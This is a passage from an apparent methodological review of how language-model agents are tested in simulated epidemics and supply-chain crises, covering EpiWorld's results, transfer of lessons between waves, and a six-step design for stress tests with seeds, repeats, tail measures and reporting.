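An agent that optimises against a learned simulator may exploit the simulator's mistakes. To check this, Memon and colleagues reran all six methods from the simulated COVID-19 test in the SEIR simulator that had produced the training data. The ranking did not change. The agent with lessons did slightly better than the world model had predicted, with a reduction of 25.5% instead of 22.0%, as did EpidRLearn, with 14.7% instead of 13.9%.

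This is good evidence that the agent wasn't just exploiting the learned model. But *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains that a correct ranking needs less accuracy than a correct percentage. Suppose policy A actually cuts hospitalisations by 12% and policy B by 2%. A simulator that adds 20 points to both will give 32% and 22%, which preserves the order but greatly overstates the effects. The order changes only if the simulator's errors for the two policies differ by more than the true gap between them.

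The two simulators also share assumptions, because the world model learned from the SEIR simulator's output. For example, both assume that a full lockdown cuts transmission by 70%. If real people complied less, both would be wrong in the same way. The rerun therefore shows that the world model learned the SEIR simulator well enough to rank these policies, but not that either simulator resembles a real epidemic.

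The real Omicron data can't be rerun this way because nobody has the equations that generated it, so the available evidence is how well the world model forecast the wave. Its average error at the peak was 0.414 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. A version of the older epidemic model epidemia had a lower error for Omicron, 0.310, in Memon and colleagues' own results, although they claim the lowest held-out peak error on all three datasets. They also trained five copies of the world model to estimate its uncertainty, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true number of hospitalisations only 73% of the time.

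Even so, most such studies do less checking than this. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) finds that most reinforcement-learning studies of epidemic policy never compare their simulators with recorded epidemics.

### A severity rule without a language model

Memon and colleagues also ran a comparison in which a rule replaced the language model. The rule set restrictions in proportion to estimated severity and used the same tools and limits. ALMutairi and Kim's medical supply chain study lacked this comparison.

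| Decision maker | Reduction in hospitalisations | Average intensity of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rule | 21.4% | 0.485 |
| Base language model | 36.5% | about 0.50 |
| Language model with lessons | 39.3% | about 0.50 |

These figures come from the SEIR simulator and a matched subset of runs, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the earlier table. In this subset, hospitalisations were about 19% lower under the base language model than under the rule. The average intensities were nearly equal, so closing more of the economy doesn't by itself explain the reduction. Memon and colleagues attribute it to better timing and targeting.

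That seems right for this rule, but the rule is a weak baseline. If it waits for severity to rise, it will impose its strictest measures after many people are infected. A rule that started strict and relaxed later could have the same average intensity and do much better over eight weeks. The experiment shows that the language model adds something beyond the tools and a simple response to severity, but a better rule might still match it.

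### Six models with and without lessons

The main results omit the number of runs per method and include no intervals. A separate test on simulated COVID-19 compares six language models, again without a measure of spread. The scores are total hospitalisations per 100,000 people, so lower is better.

| Model | Base | With fixed skills | With lessons | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1334 | 0.1371 | 0.0936 | −29.8% |
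| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.1243 | 0.1247 | 0.0924 | −25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0884 | 0.0875 | 0.0692 | −21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1332 | 0.1370 | 0.1174 | −11.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1252 | 0.1468 | 0.1172 | −6.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1413 | 0.1468 | 0.1395 | −1.3% |

All six models improved with lessons, by 16% on average, though GPT-5's 1.3% improvement could easily be chance. For GPT-5-mini, the fixed skills alone raised hospitalisations by 17%, and adding the lessons more than reversed that increase.

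Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did better without lessons than any other model did with them. It may have planned well, or it may have chosen stricter measures, which this score doesn't penalise. The software also imposes moderate restrictions whenever it can't read a model's answer, so a model that often failed to answer properly would still end up with a moderate policy. Memon and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

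(The units are puzzling too. Taken literally, 0.13 per 100,000 is about 13 hospitalisations in a state of ten million over eight weeks, far too few to test epidemic control. Another of the paper's tables for simulated COVID-19 has an average of 35 per 100,000.)

### Omicron lessons in a first wave

A regime is a period or setting with its own dynamics, such as a first wave or the Omicron wave. Within one regime, lessons carried over to new states. Memon and colleagues took lessons from California and New York and applied them to other states in the SEIR simulator. Hospitalisations were 9.0% lower than with the base language model, and lower for all 12 seeds. Some of that gain came from the tools. Compared with a version that had the tools but no lessons, hospitalisations were 4.3% lower, and lower for 11 of 12 seeds. If the lessons did nothing, a result that lopsided would occur less than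 1% of the time.

The researchers then applied lessons from the Omicron wave to a simulated first wave, in which the whole population was susceptible and R0 was between about 1.7 and 2.9. Average hospitalisations rose by 12.1%.

Their main explanation is that stricter measures brought little extra benefit during Omicron, so one lesson lowered the expected effect by 0.234. In a first wave, the next level of restrictions can matter a great deal. The simulator multiplies transmission by 1 − 0.7G, where G is 0.5 for moderate restrictions, 0.75 for strict ones and 1 for full lockdown. Early in an outbreak, each case then infects this many others:

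| R0 | Moderate | Strict | Full lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 2.9 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 0.87 |

At R0 = 1.7, an agent that stops at moderate restrictions because it predicts little benefit from strict ones lets the outbreak grow, when strict restrictions would have made it shrink. At R0 = 2.9, the same happens if the agent stops at strict restrictions because it predicts little benefit from the next level up.

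In an appendix, Memon and colleagues give a different explanation. The world model trained on real data predicted too many Omicron hospitalisations, so a lesson that lowered its estimates corrected an error. The world model trained on simulated data predicted too few hospitalisations in the held-out states, and the same lesson made that error worse. If this is the main reason, the lesson reflected a flaw in one simulator and had little to do with Omicron. The experiment changed the wave and the world model together, so it can't separate the two explanations. Testing the same lessons on both kinds of wave in a single simulator would separate them.

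The size of the harm is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one state:

| State | Without Omicron lessons | With Omicron lessons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 12.51 | 12.64 | +1.0% |
| Minnesota | 6.87 | 6.78 | −1.4% |
| Nevada | 57.74 | 74.79 | +29.5% |
| South Carolina | 11.12 | 10.29 | −7.5% |
| Washington | 88.24 | 93.28 | +5.7% |
| Average of the five | 35.30 | 39.56 | +12.1% |

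Nevada accounts for 80% of the total increase, which would be 3.6% without it. Two of the five states improved. The test is good evidence that lessons from Omicron can do serious harm elsewhere, but 12.1% is a poor estimate of how much harm to expect.

### Why more Omicron runs would not have revealed the problem

A test confined to Omicron would have missed the harm entirely. There, the lessons raised the reduction in hospitalisations from 48.0% to 59.3%, so they looked like the most valuable part of the system. Further Omicron runs would have made them look more reliable, because EpiWorld gives each lesson a confidence score of

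ρ = (1 − 1/(1 + n/5)) × a × (1 − 1/(1 + m))

where n is the number of supporting observations, a is the share that agree on the direction of the adjustment, and m is the number of states they come from. The lesson from California and New York has 21 observations and 86% agreement, which gives 0.81 × 0.86 × 0.67, or about 0.46. More observations from the same wave raise the score, but nothing in the formula lowers it when the lesson is used in a different wave. All the observations also come from simulated outcomes, so a consistent error in the world model would look like strong agreement.

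The tags that decide when the agent retrieves a lesson don't solve this. They include compliance, hospital capacity, vaccination and political leaning, but not the variant or the share of people already immune. A lesson qualifies if it shares two tags with the current situation, so a lesson from an earlier wave can qualify because the state's politics and hospital capacity are the same, even if the variant and the level of immunity have changed.

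Researchers have found similar failures outside epidemics. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which a control reverses direction between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the new level. Two of them fixed their programs by making the direction a setting supplied each time. A comparable fix for EpiWorld would be to store the effect of stricter measures as a function of immunity instead of a fixed adjustment. Memory from other environments can also help. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), it improved an agent's results on the software benchmark SWE-bench but worsened them on another benchmark, AppWorld.

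Memon and colleagues now build a separate set of lessons for each infection setting. This avoids carrying old lessons into the wrong wave, but the agent has no suitable lessons at the start of a new wave, when it would need them most.

### Eight weeks of past data

With an eight-week horizon, a hospitalisation postponed past week eight counts the same as a prevented one. If R0 is 1.7 and the agent keeps a state in full lockdown for all eight weeks, infections fall and the agent scores very well. But nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the outbreak can start again when the state reopens in week nine. Hospital admissions also lag behind infections, so the agent could relax restrictions in the last week without lowering its score much. Running the simulation for several more months would expose both problems.

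The real-data test is retrospective. Like the comparison with historical drug shortages, it uses recorded outcomes, but those records show only what happened under the policies that states adopted, so the world model has to predict what would have happened under the agent's choices. In a case study of Ohio during the Delta wave, the agent's measures lowered the predicted peak by 1.68 hospitalisations per 100,000. The world model's average error in reproducing the state's actual history was almost as large, at 1.56. Some of that error may cancel out when the same model predicts outcomes under both policies, but a benefit so close in size to the error is hard to trust.

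Predictions for unusual combinations of measures are even less reliable. The 13 kinds of measure can form about 52 million packages, but the training period has only about 2,200 weekly records across all states, and many of those must share a package. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the model extrapolates when the agent proposes a combination absent from the historical data. In such cases, a learned simulator can predict better results than would really occur. In *WorldGym* (2025), researchers added random noise to a robot's control program so that its actions no longer resembled the training data, and their learned simulator significantly overestimated how well the robot would do.

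### Agents for several states at once

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (January 2026) gives each US state its own agent. The agents exchange information and then control travel into their states in a simulator fitted to data from April to December 2020. The study varied more of the policy design than EpiWorld did. It compared three interventions: moving arrivals between weeks without changing the total, halving arrivals from one chosen state, and screening travellers from one chosen state. It also tested planning horizons of 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks, groups of 5 and 20 states, and six language models. The five-state comparison ran each intervention five times.

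Moving arrivals between weeks cut infections in the five states by 25.7% and deaths by 34.0% compared with the historical policy. It also did better than an expert-designed travel rule and random changes. Halving arrivals cut infections by more than half in three states but raised them by over 10% in Arizona and Virginia, because travellers kept out of one state went to another. An average over the five states would not have shown these increases.

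The twenty-state results raise doubts about the size of these effects. In Alabama, average daily new cases fell by 62% to 68% under all four policies tested, although two only changed the timing of arrivals and another only screened travellers from one state. Policies this different are unlikely to have nearly the same large effect. If the historical figures are recorded cases rather than a simulation of historical travel, some of the apparent benefit may be simulator error. Running the simulator with the historical travel pattern would show how much.

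The researchers fitted the simulated disease to 2020 data and did not vary its severity, so they never tested their agents on a more contagious virus or on a later wave in which many people were already immune.

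## How to design a stress test that can find failure

None of the main studies described so far reports the level of stress at which a language-model agent breaks down. A test that could find it has six steps:

1. State the claim and define failure before the first run.
2. Choose the factors to vary, with levels on both sides of the likely breaking point.
3. Run simple reference policies on the same events.
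4. Choose which combinations of levels to run, and divide the runs between environment seeds and agent repeats.
5. Analyse the bad runs as well as the average, and rerun the worst results on new seeds.
6. Report every configuration, including those in which the agent failed or crashed.

### A claim that the test could refute

The claim "the agent is robust" is too vague for a test to disprove. A testable version might be that, with outages of up to four weeks, the agent meets at least 95% of demand on time in nine runs out of ten and costs at most 10% more than a named ordering rule. This version specifies the range of stress, the outcome, the share of runs that must succeed and the comparison.

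The choice of outcome measure can determine which policy looks better. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) simulated six relief centres that share perishable supplies after a disaster. Its agents, which use reinforcement learning and no language model, met 63% of total demand, while a simple rule that ships surplus stock to the other centres in equal shares met 70%. In the worst-served centre, the agents met about 36% of demand and the rule 34%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had trained the agents to favour the worst-served centre, so they had a good reason to judge them by that measure. A tester who chose the measure after seeing the results could make the same agents look worse than the rule or slightly better.

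A failure standard can also include hard constraints, which is how Rabanser and colleagues treat safety violations. An agent that shipped expired medicine would then fail no matter how good its service level was. Runs that stop because the simulator can't carry out the agent's plan should also count as failures unless the real system would have a fallback.

### Factors and levels

The main factors are those that change what the agent should do: severity, disruption rate, outage length, lead time and demand. Prompt wording matters too, but making it another factor would multiply the number of cells (combinations of factor levels). Writing three equivalent prompts and assigning them to runs at random avoids this. The measured spread then includes the variation due to wording, which a user who didn't know the best wording would also face.

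Outage length deserves its own factor because the same disruption rate can come with short or long outages. In ALMutairi and Kim's medical supply chain, each agent had a 10% chance of a disruption every day, regardless of the previous day. An outage of three days or more begins when three failed days follow a working one, which has a 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009, chance of starting on any given day. Each agent therefore has about 0.08 such outages on average in a 90-day run.

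| Daily disruption rate | Chance of at least one outage of three days or more in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 25% | 66% |

Raising the disruption rate from 10% to 25% multiplies the number of disrupted days by 2.5 and the chance of a long outage by more than eight. In a thirty-day run at 10%, any one agent has only about a 2.5% chance of a long outage, so most such runs never test whether that agent can survive one.

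Suppose the share of disrupted days stays at 10%, but each outage has a one-in-five chance of ending each day, so outages last five days on average. A new outage must then begin on 2% of days, which makes an average of 1.8 outages in 90 days. The chance that an outage lasts at least three days is 0.8², or 64%, so the expected number of outages that long is 1.8 × 0.64, or about 1.15, compared with 0.08 when days are independent. The chance of at least one is roughly 70%, slightly more than at a 25% disruption rate with independent days. If a paper reports only "a 10% disruption rate", readers can't tell whether the disrupted days were independent or grouped into longer outages.

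The levels need to extend past the breaking point, and a cheap rule can help find where that is likely to be. Suppose a warehouse holds four weeks of stock, demand is steady, and deliveries stop for L weeks during a 26-week run. A rule that simply keeps the warehouse full before the outage will leave L − 4 weeks of demand unmet. Its service level is

1 − (L − 4)/26

which falls below 95% when L exceeds 5.3 weeks. A tester who tried outages of one, two, three and four weeks would get four perfect scores. Levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 weeks would be much more useful. An agent that manages stock badly may fail well before 5.3 weeks, and one that builds up extra stock after a warning may last longer. If it passes at nine weeks, the tester can raise the level again. In a simulator with random demand there is no such formula, but running the rule on hundreds of seeds at twenty levels involves no model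 calls.

The breaking point also depends on the length of the run. Over 52 weeks, the same rule keeps service above 95% until the outage reaches 6.6 weeks, because the extra quiet weeks raise average service. Measuring service over a fixed window that covers the shock and the recovery avoids this effect.

The nine-week outage is meant to measure a margin of safety, so it doesn't have to be a realistic forecast. If the longest outage on record is three weeks, a test that stops there can't distinguish an agent that fails at nine weeks, which has a wide margin, from one that fails at three and a half, which has almost none. Records of real crises are still useful for showing which part of the range has already happened. For a second test, Chowdhury and colleagues used county power-outage records from Hurricane Ian in 2022 to set the timing of the disruption, and registrations for federal aid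 to set its relative severity.

The objection is stronger when a tester uses the extreme levels to choose between agents. A simulator is less reliable far from the data it was built on, and preparing for the worst case worsens results in ordinary years. Ivanov notes that worst-case optimisation methods tend to recommend quite pessimistic supply network designs. It therefore makes sense to use extreme levels to find the breaking point but to give realistic levels more weight when choosing an agent.

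### Reference policies on identical events

Comparing the agent with a simple rule and, where possible, an optimiser helps explain each failure. If the agent fails where the rule succeeds, the agent is at fault. If only the optimiser succeeds, a better policy may exist, or success may have required information about the future that the agent lacked.

These comparisons are much more precise when every policy faces the same events. Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated used-car dealer in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*. Within each of their thirty seeds, all four policies faced the same stream of customers, random draws for purchases, shock dates and randomness in supply, so a policy's higher earnings on a given seed could not be due to luck with customers.

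Let A and B be the results of two policies on the same seed. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero with separate seeds but usually positive with shared seeds, because a bad sequence of events then hurts both policies. The difference between the policies therefore varies less when they share seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this benefit by comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. For one training objective, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the 44 runs were treated as 22 pairs, but −0.097 to 0.018 when they were treated as unrelated, which would have left the direction of the effect in doubt.

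Pairing runs by random seed removes less noise when the agents are language models. In the simulated market of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), the seeds fixed the starting conditions and the order in which agents acted, but the models' sampling still added noise to the paired comparisons.

Running the agent and the rule on the same seeds removes the variation between seeds from the comparison, but not the agent's own randomness. Suppose costs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20, by the same amounts for the agent and the rule, and the agent's randomness adds a standard deviation of 30. The difference between one agent run and one rule run then has a variance of 20² + 30² + 20² = 1,700 with separate seeds and 30² = 900 with shared seeds. Over thirty seeds, pairing lowers the standard error from 7.5 to 5.5, a worthwhile gain for no extra runs.

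When runs share a seed, the shocks also need to be generated in advance, as described earlier, so that an extra random draw can't shift the later ones. This is hard in an epidemic model that simulates individual people, because the policy affects who meets whom and who falls ill, so it is hard to list every event beforehand. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) proposes calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 9". The event then gets the same number under every policy, however many events came before it.

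They also describe a useful check that adds a placebo vaccine to the simulation. The placebo requires an extra random draw for each recipient but protects nobody. If adding it changes the epidemic, the extra draws have shifted the random numbers used for other events. In a supply chain simulation, the equivalent would be an order of zero units that still triggers a random draw for a truck breakdown.

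### One shock at a time, or several together

Cho and colleagues tested each of four policies without shocks, with demand shocks, with supply shocks and with both. One policy used a fixed markup and a standard restocking rule. The other three replaced the markup, the restocking rule or both with learned policies. The table shows total profit in millions of dollars.

| Policy | No shocks | Demand shocks | Supply shocks | Both |
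|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed markup and restocking rule | 520.5 | 517.2 | 469.5 | 467.3 |
| Learned pricing only | 648.3 | 667.2 | 628.2 | 608.7 |
| Learned restocking only | 526.8 | 522.9 | 480.1 | 480.0 |
| Both learned | 672.8 | 677.1 | 609.2 | 664.7 |

A tester who had run only the first three columns could try to predict the fourth by adding the separate effects of the two shocks. For learned pricing alone, this gives 648.3 + 18.9 − 20.1 = 647.1. For the policy that learned both decisions, it gives 672.8 + 4.3 − 63.6 = 613.5. The fully learned policy would therefore be predicted to trail by 34 million, but it led by 56 million in the actual runs.

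The 95% intervals for these two policies range from ±14 to ±33, and the reversal under supply shocks alone could be chance. But the prediction was off by about 90 million, more than its margin of error of roughly 68 million, even without the benefit of pairing. Cho and colleagues also simulated a longer combined shock. The extra profit from learning both decisions together, beyond the sum of the separate gains, was unclear during the shock (between −5,000 and 34,000 dollars per period) but large in the recovery (30,000 to 76,000), which a simulation that ended with the shock would have missed.

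Varying one factor at a time misses such interactions and gives less precise estimates from the same number of runs. With four factors at two levels each, a one-factor design has five cells: a baseline and one cell for each factor at its high level. A full factorial design has sixteen cells, one for each combination. Suppose a tester has 80 runs, with independent noise and the standard deviations of 20 and 30 used above. The one-factor design puts 16 runs in each cell and estimates each effect by comparing 16 runs with 16 others, with a standard error of 12.7. The factorial design puts five runs in each cell, but each factor is at its high level in half of all runs, so each estimate compares 40 runs with 40 others. This lowers the standard error to 8.1, and the design also measures the interactions.

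A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. With four factors, the tester can run only the eight cells in which an even number of factors are at the high level. Ten runs in each cell give the same standard error of 8.1 for the four main effects, provided that three-factor interactions are small. But the two-factor interactions become mixed in pairs. If the factors are severity, disruption rate, lead time and demand volatility, the tester can't separate the interaction of severity and lead time from that of disruption rate and demand volatility. If their combined effect is large, running the other eight cells will separate them. There is strong reason to expect such an effect in epidemics, because a reporting delay does much more harm when the disease is more contagious.

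Testing each factor at two levels is enough to show which factors matter. For this screening, cost or service level is a better outcome than pass or fail, because when every run at a given combination of settings passes, the pass rate doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Two levels don't locate the breaking point, so a severity sweep should follow, with the other factors held at the values where the agent performed worst.

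### Dividing runs between seeds and repeats

Write the result of repeat j on seed i as

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

where μ is the true average, a_i is the effect of the seed's events, and e_ij is the effect of the agent's own randomness. Their variances are σ_env² and σ_agent². With S seeds and m repeats on each, the overall average contains S independent seed effects and Sm independent agent effects, so its variance is

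σ_env²/S + σ_agent²/(Sm)

More repeats reduce only the second term. The table uses σ_env = 20 and σ_agent = 30 again, with thirty runs in every row.

| Environment seeds | Repeats per seed | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 20.7 |

The last row is especially misleading because the data would not show the problem. Thirty repeats on one seed vary only with the agent's randomness, so the usual formula would give a standard error of 30/√30, or 5.5. The least precise design in the table would thus report the smallest error bar. (If the tester cares only about that one sequence of events, such as a replay of a particular historical shortage, 5.5 is the right figure.)

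Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found this error on a real benchmark. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave error bars about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to rank. Repeating runs helped very little because the typical model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five on about four-fifths of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

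Repeats can be worth more in a simulated crisis, where small differences between runs have fifty decisions in which to grow. With the standard deviations above, unlimited repeats on a fixed set of seeds would narrow the interval by up to 45%. But new seeds reduce both terms, so they are the better choice unless each one is expensive. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats, which in this notation is

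m = (σ_agent/σ_env) × √(c_seed/c_run)

where c_seed is the cost of preparing a new seed and c_run the cost of one agent run. A new seed for a simple simulator costs almost nothing, so one repeat is best. If each seed also needs an optimiser's solution that costs as much as four agent runs, the formula gives three repeats.

A tester still needs at least two repeats on some seeds to estimate σ_agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three repeats.

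The pilot's standard deviations also show how many runs a comparison needs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents by repeating a 500-task benchmark ten times in each of twelve configurations. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass one looked at, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents at the usual 5% threshold, each agent needs about

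n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. At their typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. For a paired comparison, one drops the factor of 2 and uses the standard deviation of the differences. In the warehouse example with a standard deviation of 30, detecting a cost difference of 20 between the agent and the rule takes 18 shared seeds. With separate seeds, it would take 34 for each policy.

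Repeated runs are most useful near the breaking point, where the same agent can pass or fail on the same events. A hospital would want to know whether its ordering agent succeeds every time or only sometimes, and a steady overall average can hide the difference. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated an evaluation of one coding model five times and found that the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time.

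### What a full grid costs

Combining four severities, three disruption rates, three lead times and two demand patterns gives 72 cells. With ten seeds per cell and three repeats per seed, the test needs 2,160 runs, or 112,320 decisions if each run covers a year of weekly decisions. At about $4 per run, roughly what Wodecki and colleagues paid for each year-long run of their factory agent, the test would cost about $8,640. That is hard to justify for a first look at an agent, and Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups.

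Most of those runs would be in cells where the answer is already obvious. Testing in stages requires fewer model runs. The tester first runs the ordering rule in all 72 cells, which needs no model calls, and identifies the levels at which the rule starts to fail. The language model then runs only in the stages below.

| Stage | Cells | Seeds | Repeats | Runs | Weekly decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
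| Screen four factors with a half-fraction | 8 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 4,160 |
| Two severity sweeps with six levels each | 12 | 10 | 1 | 120 | 6,240 |
| Confirm the cells near the breaking point | 4 | 30 | 2 | 240 | 12,480 |
| Total | | | | 440 | 22,880 |

This is about a fifth of the full grid and would cost $1,760 at the same price. More than half of the runs go to four cells, which lowers their standard error from the full grid's 8.4 to 5.3.

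The staged plan can miss an isolated failure in a cell it never tests. For instance, an agent might handle short and long lead times but mishandle a medium one because of a quirk in how it reads the prompt. Running each of the 72 cells once would cost another $288 and catch such a failure if it happened consistently, but would probably miss one that happened in a tenth of runs.

Large failures also take few runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a ten-point difference on their benchmark takes only one or two runs per agent. Finding the stress level at which service falls from 98% to 60% takes far fewer runs per cell than ranking two good agents, so when runs are limited, it makes more sense to skip the ranking than the harder settings.

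### Tails, regret and the worst cell

Of the two agents in the discussion of tail outcomes, one has costs of 100 in all thirty runs, and the other has costs of 60 in twenty-nine runs and 1,000 in the last.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 100 | 91 |
| 90th percentile | 100 | 60 |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 100 | 373 |
| Worst run | 100 | 1,000 |

A quantile such as the 90th percentile is the cost that 90% of runs stay at or below. It favours the erratic agent even more than the mean does, because it doesn't depend on how bad the remaining runs are. The average of the worst 10% of runs, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), does reflect the danger. Here it is (1,000 + 60 + 60)/3, or about 373.

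CVaR needs many runs. With thirty, the worst 10% is only three runs, and a disaster that happens on average once in thirty runs has a 36% chance of not appearing. A tester needs 400 runs to have twenty in the worst 5%. A sensible compromise is to calculate CVaR only in the few cells that matter most and to list the worst individual runs for the rest.

Regret is the agent's cost minus a reference policy's cost on the same seed. The erratic agent's cost was 1,000 on one seed. If the ordering rule's cost on that seed was 950, the regret is 50, and the events led to high costs under both policies. If the rule's cost was only 70, the regret is 930, and the agent's decisions caused most of the loss.

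Regret also makes worst-cell scores more informative. The cell with the highest cost is usually just the one with the harshest shock. In this example, the agent's real weakness is at medium severity:

| Severity | Agent's cost | Rule's cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Medium | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| High | 500 | 480 | 20 |

A worst-cell score tends to make an agent look worse than it is, because the worst of many noisy results is partly due to bad luck. Suppose an agent has the same true regret in all 72 cells, and each estimate has a standard error of 8.4. The highest of 72 independent estimates will be about 2.4 standard errors above the true value on average, so the worst cell will look about 20 units worse than it is. A larger grid increases this bias. Two agents' worst-cell scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same cells with the same numbers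 of runs, and even then the agent with noisier results will tend to look worse.

The remedy is to rerun the suspicious cells on new seeds and base the estimate on the new runs only. In the example, the apparent 20 units would shrink to around zero, while a real weakness would remain. The confirmation stage in the cheaper plan does this, so its thirty seeds must differ from those in the earlier stages.

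To estimate the breaking point, testers need the full failure standard, including the share of runs that must succeed. Suppose the agent keeps service above 95% in 10 of 10 runs when the outage lasts four weeks, 7 of 10 at five weeks, 2 of 10 at six and none at nine. If it must succeed in at least 90% of runs, a straight line between the four-week and five-week results puts the breaking point at 4.3 weeks. If half is enough, a line between the five-week and six-week results puts it at 5.4 weeks. Without the required share, the same data could support either the claim that the agent fails before the ordering rule does or the claim that it fails after.

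The estimate also needs an interval. One way to get one is to draw ten seeds at random from the ten used, allowing repeats, then recalculate the breaking point, and to repeat this process a thousand times. Each draw must keep all of a seed's results together, for the same reason that Zhou and colleagues resample whole problems instead of individual runs. Ten seeds per level will give a wide interval. Even if all ten runs at four weeks succeed, the true failure rate there could plausibly be as high as 26%, by the earlier calculation for runs without failures.

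### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell a robust agent from an easy test:

- the claim and the failure standard, with the date on which the testers fixed them
- the exact model version, prompts, tools, correction rules and sampling settings
- the levels of every factor, including how long outages last and whether failures are independent
- the number of environment seeds and the number of agent repeats, as two separate figures
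- the results of the reference policies on the same seeds
- the results of every cell, including crashes and cells in which no plan could succeed
- the estimated breaking point with its interval, or the highest level tested if the agent never failed
- which results come from the search for failures and which from the confirmation runs

Sampling settings are easy to leave unrecorded. The first study in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* used the server's default settings and did not record the seeds for individual answers, so nobody can reproduce those answers exactly. The second study fixed and recorded the settings, the context length and a seed for each call.

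A good report also gives each effect alongside its run-to-run spread. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) repeated its complete evaluation of two models three times. The standard deviation between repeats was at most 4.3 points, while the main effects for those models were 28.6 and 40.5 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of spread, but that is enough when the effects are this large.

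For the warehouse agent, the main finding could then be reported in two sentences (the interval here is invented): "The agent met the 95% service standard in at least nine runs out of ten for outages of up to 4.3 weeks (95% interval 3.5 to 5.1). On the same seeds, the ordering rule did so for outages of up to 5.3 weeks."
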